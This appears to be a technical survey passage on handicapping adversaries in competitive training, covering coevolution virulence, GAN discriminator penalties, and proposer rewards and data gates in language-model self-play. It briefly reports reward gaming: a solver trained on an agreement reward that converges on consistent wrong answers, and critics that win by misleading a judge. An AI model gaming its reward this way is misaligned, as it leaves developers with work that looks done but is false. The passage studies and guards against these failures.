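A parasite that kills its host too quickly may not live long enough to spread, so many natural parasites do only moderate harm. Cartlidge and Bullock applied this idea to competing programs in 2002 and developed it in a longer paper in 2004. With *reduced virulence*, an adversary's reward is

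f(x, v) = 2x/v − x²/v²,

where x is its win rate and v is the virulence, a setting between 0.5 and 1. The reward peaks at 1 when x equals v. For an adversary that wins every round at v = 0.75, it is 2/0.75 − 1/0.5625, or about 0.89.

| Win rate | Reward at v = 1 | Reward at v = 0.75 | Reward at v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

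When v = 1, an adversary always earns more reward by winning more rounds, but when v = 0.75, an adversary that loses a quarter of its rounds earns more than one that never loses.

Cartlidge and Bullock tried this in the counting-ones game, where the string with more 1s wins. In one run, the populations disengaged from generation 250 to generation 500. When the researchers repeated that run with the same random seed but lowered v to 0.75 at generation 250, the populations stayed engaged. With v at 0.75 from the start, the populations never disengaged, and the learners kept a high number of 1s.

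The formula has to take effect early, because once every adversary wins every round, they all get the same reward, whatever v is. It can also hold back adversaries that are already weak, because Cartlidge and Bullock divide each adversary's win rate by that of the best current adversary. If the best one wins only 40% of its rounds, a v of 0.75 favours adversaries that win 30%.

Low virulence can also let the two populations settle into a close contest at a level well below the best possible play. Cartlidge (2011), in *Using EStA*, describes a program that lets people adjust v during a run, and calls choosing v a balancing act.

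Rewarding variety is not a substitute for handicapping the stronger side. In a second game, Cartlidge and Bullock tried splitting the reward for beating an opponent among all the players that beat it. This kept the strategies varied, but the populations could get stuck in a stable mixture of mediocre ones. With reduced virulence, which handicaps the stronger side, the scores stayed varied and the populations were less likely to get stuck.

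### Adjusting the handicap during a run

The right v depends on how large the adversary's advantage is, and this can change during a run. *Adaptive virulence* therefore adds a small change Δ to v in every generation:

Δ = μ · Δ_previous + α(1 − μ)(τ − X),

where X is the population's average score and τ is the target for it. The recommended settings are τ = 0.56, α = 0.0125 and μ = 0.3. If the adversaries keep winning 90% of their rounds, Δ settles at 0.0125 × (0.56 − 0.9), or about −0.004. At that rate, v takes about 59 generations to fall from 1 to 0.75.

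Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge proposed a blunter method in 2021, *substitution of the fittest*. It starts from δ, the difference between the two populations' average scores. Whenever δ grows, the program replaces some of the best players on the winning side with copies of the worst, and does the reverse on the losing side. It then lowers the winners' scores by δ and raises the losers' by the same amount. In a population of n players, the number of replacements is

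n · δ^(1/δ),

rounded up. With 25 players, this is 1 when δ is 0.3 and 7 when δ is 0.5. When one side wins every round, δ is 1 and the formula gives 25, so the whole population would replace itself and nothing changes. Like reduced virulence, the method has to act before that point.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared the two methods in the counting-ones game. They used 50 combinations of built-in advantages, with 50 runs of 1,000 generations for each.

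| Number of combinations, out of 50, in which | Adaptive virulence | Substitution of the fittest |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 runs stayed engaged | 12 | 38 |
| At least 40 runs stayed engaged | 42 | 49 |
| All 50 runs produced a perfect learner | 18 | 18 |
| At least 40 runs produced a perfect learner | 21 | 20 |

Substitution kept the contest going far more reliably than adaptive virulence but didn't produce better learners. One reason is that populations under adaptive virulence often disengaged only after a perfect learner had appeared. The comparison was also unfavorable to adaptive virulence because its settings came from shorter runs with a narrower range of advantages. Still, a developer who judged the two methods by how even the contest was would have overrated substitution.

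Substitution needs no tuning, but suddenly removing the best players could cause trouble in harder tasks. Adaptive virulence has been tested more. *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization* (2011) also tested it on sorting procedures and maze navigation, where it was more efficient than either fixed reduced virulence or an archive of past opponents.

### Restraining a discriminator

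In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow argues against weakening a GAN's discriminator, because a GAN works by estimating the ratio of real to generated probability, and only the best possible discriminator estimates it correctly. If the generator's gradient vanishes, he would change the loss and leave the discriminator strong. *Physics-Constrained Generative Adversarial Networks for 3D Turbulence* (2022) reports that weakening the discriminator can work, but that doing so limited how good its GAN could become. Many later methods instead limit how confident the discriminator's output can be or how abruptly it can change.

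*Label smoothing* changes the discriminator's target for real images from 1 to, say, 0.9. If the target for fakes is β, the best discriminator becomes

D*(x) = (0.9 · p_data(x) + β · p_g(x)) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

Goodfellow recommends leaving β at zero. Otherwise the generator's own output raises D*, which can reward the generator for repeating its mistakes. With β at zero, D* can't exceed 0.9, which discourages the discriminator from making extreme predictions about real images. But D* is still zero wherever there are fakes and no real images, so smoothing the labels doesn't restore a gradient that vanished because real and fake images don't overlap.

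Adding noise to the images does help with that, because it thickens the thin sheets on which they lie until the sheets overlap. *Gradient penalties* have a similar effect without spoiling the images. The two common ones are

R1 = (γ/2) · E_real[‖∇D‖²] and R2 = (γ/2) · E_fake[‖∇D‖²],

where ∇D is the slope of the discriminator's output. R1 penalises steep slopes at real images and R2 at generated ones. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, cite an earlier proof that in the original GAN, R1 roughly amounts to adding noise of variance γ to the real images, and R2 to the fakes. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) had used a penalty that pulls the slope towards 1, which failed to converge in Mescheder and colleagues' example. R1 and R2 pull the slope towards zero.

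Huang and colleagues built a GAN called R3GAN around both penalties. They also changed the loss so that the discriminator compares each fake with a real image. An ordinary discriminator only has to separate fakes from real images, so the generator can move all its images just past a single boundary without producing most kinds of real image. Huang and colleagues tested combinations of the loss and penalties on a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image.

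| Loss | R1 only | R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Training diverged | 693 kinds generated |
| Each fake compared with a real image | Training diverged | 1,000 kinds generated |

The penalties kept training stable and the paired comparison kept the range of fakes from narrowing, so neither could replace the other. R1 alone probably failed because a penalty on real images has little effect around early fakes, which are far from the real images.

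A discriminator can also win by memorising its training images and treating everything else as fake. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, prevent this by randomly distorting both real and generated images before the discriminator sees them. Each distortion, such as a rotation or a change of colour, occurs with probability p. The program raises p when the discriminator gives a positive output for more than about 80% of the real training images, and lowers it when the share is smaller.

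The distortions must still let the generator learn what undistorted images look like. If the program rotated every image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random, the generator couldn't learn which way up a face should be. If it leaves some images alone, upright faces are the most common and the generator can learn to produce them. Karras and colleagues found that values of p below about 0.8 were usually safe. Strong distortion helped with 2,000 training images, but with 140,000 every kind of distortion did harm. *Deceive D* (2021) describes another way to confuse the discriminator, which is to present some fakes as real. The method also adjusts how often this happens during training, because doing it too much could weaken the discriminator.

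Developers can also change how many updates each side gets, though they often give the discriminator more. *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs* (2017) uses five critic updates for every generator update, because a Wasserstein critic is useful only when it is close to optimal. For ordinary GANs, Goodfellow reports that extra discriminator updates usually brought no clear improvement.

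### GANs after R3GAN

On pictures of faces, R3GAN scored 2.75 on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. The older StyleGAN2 scored 3.78. Huang and colleagues had not tested R3GAN on large images or text-to-image generation. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) then reported state-of-the-art results for generating images in a single step, with a quarter of the training that strong rivals needed.

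In *ROAD* (October 2026), Li, You and Huang applied similar restraints to text-to-image generation. They started from SDXL, a model that builds an image in many steps, and used one adversarial loss to train a version that needs only one step. Their critic collapsed unless they limited how strongly its layers could amplify a change in the input. With these limits, the one-step model had an FID of 14.54.

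Image quality still got worse late in training. The critic saw each image through a fixed random mixture of a frozen network's features. It separated real images from fakes by about 5 points with that mixture but by almost nothing with a new one, so it had learned to rely on that particular mixture. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps improved the FID to 12.08, and a stricter slope penalty improved it to 11.03, against 19.29 for the original SDXL. Distorting the images as Karras and colleagues did barely helped, which suggests that memorised images were not the main problem.

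A larger frozen network made the results worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to the balance between the two players. They say their method improves that balance but doesn't fully solve the problem. Gradient penalties have made GANs much easier to train, but a stronger critic can still lead to a worse generator.

### Problems that are hard but possible

In some self-play schemes for language models, one model, the *proposer*, writes problems and another solves them. The obvious reward for the proposer, 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, is highest for problems that nobody can solve.

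A developer can instead reward problems of medium difficulty, for example with 4p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This reward is highest when p is one half, which suits GRPO. The AlphaStar league's rule for choosing opponents, x(1 − x), also peaks at a success rate of one half.

A *regret objective* rewards the difference between the best achievable score on a problem and the solver's score. Nobody knows the best achievable score, so a reference model's score can stand in for it. An impossible problem earns nothing because the reference model fails too. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe a similar idea from 1998, the "friendly competitor", which rewarded tests that were easy for one population and hard for another.

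These invented problems show where the three rewards differ:

| Problem | Solver succeeds | Reference model succeeds | 1 − p | 4p(1 − p) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 95% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Hard but learnable | 40% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Far too hard for this solver | 0% | 60% | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Guessing a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

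The middling-difficulty reward is highest for the coin toss, from which the solver can learn nothing. Regret is zero for the coin toss but highest for a problem the solver never solves, which GRPO can't learn from either. A developer could combine the two by rewarding regret only on problems the solver solves at least occasionally.

Regret could also work for attackers, by rewarding attacks that beat the learner but not a reference defender. An attack that wins by confusing the judge would probably beat both, so it would earn little. But an attack on a real weakness that both models share would also earn little.

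### Filtering out broken problems

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good reward is enough to keep such a scheme working. Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, played both roles. As proposer it wrote a short Python program and an input, and as solver it predicted the output. The proposer's reward was 1 − p.

In some training runs, a *data gate* executed every program twice and admitted it to the training data only if both executions finished with the same output. Other training runs admitted anything in the right format. Pu and colleagues also varied the rewards. The solver earned reward either for predicting the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts, 16 in all. To calculate p, they compared the solver's answers with either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

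They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output. In cells below with two figures, the first is for a proposer scored against true outputs and the second is for a proposer scored against its own claims.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
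| On | Agreement | 67%, 67% | 63%, 60% |
| Off | True output | 0.2%, 0.6% | 50%, 58% |
| Off | Agreement | 0.2%, 0.7% | 38%, 18% |
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |

Without the gate, the Python data filled up with programs whose output depended on incidental details, such as Python's random ordering of some collections. Even a reward based on the true output was then useless, because no solver could have predicted that output. With the agreement reward, the solver learned to give the same answer 16 times. Within about 200 steps, its answers nearly always matched each other and were nearly always wrong. By then its rewards were also all equal, so GRPO could no longer correct it.

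Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. The Python results support this well, but in the artificial language the reward made a large difference without the gate. They explain that this language can't produce ambiguous programs, so it already has the gate's effect for a solver scored against true outputs. They used 1 − p as the proposer's reward throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how a regret objective would have done. Regret would have given little reward for programs with unpredictable outputs.

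They next let a share of the rejected programs through, using the agreement reward. With 5% let through, accuracy barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on the training data rose from 0.16 to 0.44. With 20%, accuracy was still 65.1%. With 40%, it was 0.4%, although a broader test that included other tasks still showed no decline from before training. The gap on the training data therefore gave by far the earliest warning.

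In another run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through. Accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% for a gate that stayed strict throughout. A 5% leak from the start had only a tiny effect, so some of this difference may be chance variation between runs.

The strict gate also has a drawback. Late in training, less than 1% of the proposer's output entered the training data, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the stored problems. Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside, since loosening the gate made things worse.

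### Matching the limit to the fault

| Limit on | Examples | Fault it addresses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Word limits, slope penalties, substitution of the fittest | One side wins every round; slope penalties also reduce cycling | The adversary becomes too weak to find subtle errors |
| Reward | Reduced virulence, middling difficulty, regret | One side wins every round, or the adversary sets impossible tasks | A close but mediocre contest |
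| Information | Noise, distorted images, redrawn mixtures | The adversary memorises examples or relies on shortcuts | The learner copies the distortion |
| Learning speed | A lower learning rate, fewer updates | One side improves too quickly | The fault may only arrive later |

Tava's attacker illustrates the last risk, since its attacks still became similar when it trained at half the usual learning rate. Using a smaller verifier limits the verifier's strength, and Kirchner and colleagues' smallest one was too weak to train the prover well.

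Handicapping the adversary doesn't fix a judge that can be misled. If a critic wins 90% of its rounds by misleading the judge, reduced virulence might lower that to 60%, but the remaining wins would be just as false. The win rate would look more balanced while the solver kept learning from the same bad objections. A developer should therefore audit the judge before handicapping the critic.

### Taking the handicap off

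A learner that has trained only against restrained opponents may fail against one at full strength. This matters more for a defender, which after training will face attackers with no reason to hold back, than for a solver, which will face problems rather than opponents. A restrained critic harms a solver only if it leaves errors unexposed.

The usual answer is to raise the adversary's strength in stages and remove the handicap for testing. The counting-ones game provides some direct evidence for this, because the number of 1s measures how well a learner would do against any opponent. In Cartlidge and Bullock's example runs, learners that faced unrestrained adversaries stopped learning from them, and so ended up worse than those that faced moderately restrained ones. But learners that faced the most restrained adversaries fell short of the best possible play, which Cartlidge and Bullock say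 requires stronger selection. Adaptive virulence strengthens selection automatically by raising v again when the adversaries' average score falls below the target.

Image generators provide more evidence, since developers can judge the images without the handicapped discriminator. Karras and colleagues got better images by adapting the amount of distortion during training than by using the best fixed amount, which was too strong early and too weak later, so in their case the handicap had to grow. Huang and colleagues start with a penalty ten times its final weight and relax it early in training, while the probability of distortion rises from zero. They introduced this schedule to speed up early training, but their results don't show how much it contributed.

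*Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks* (2016) lets the generator adjust how strong its opposition is. The generator trains against several discriminators and can soften their combined score, but it gets a small bonus for facing the stronger ones. A generator that is far behind can therefore train against easier opposition for a while, and the bonus encourages it to face stronger discriminators later.

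These results show that stages can work, but bit strings and images are very different from arguments between language models. An unrestricted critic has more ways to win, some unrelated to the solver's errors. Suppose a developer limits a critic to 50 words and raises the limit to 100 and then 150 as its win rate falls. At each stage, the developer can freeze the solver and train a separate, unlimited critic on problems with known answers. If that critic finds many real errors that the limited one missed, the developer should raise the limit. If it wins mainly by getting correct solutions rejected, the developer should fix the judge first, because a higher limit would only teach the solver to avoid correct work.
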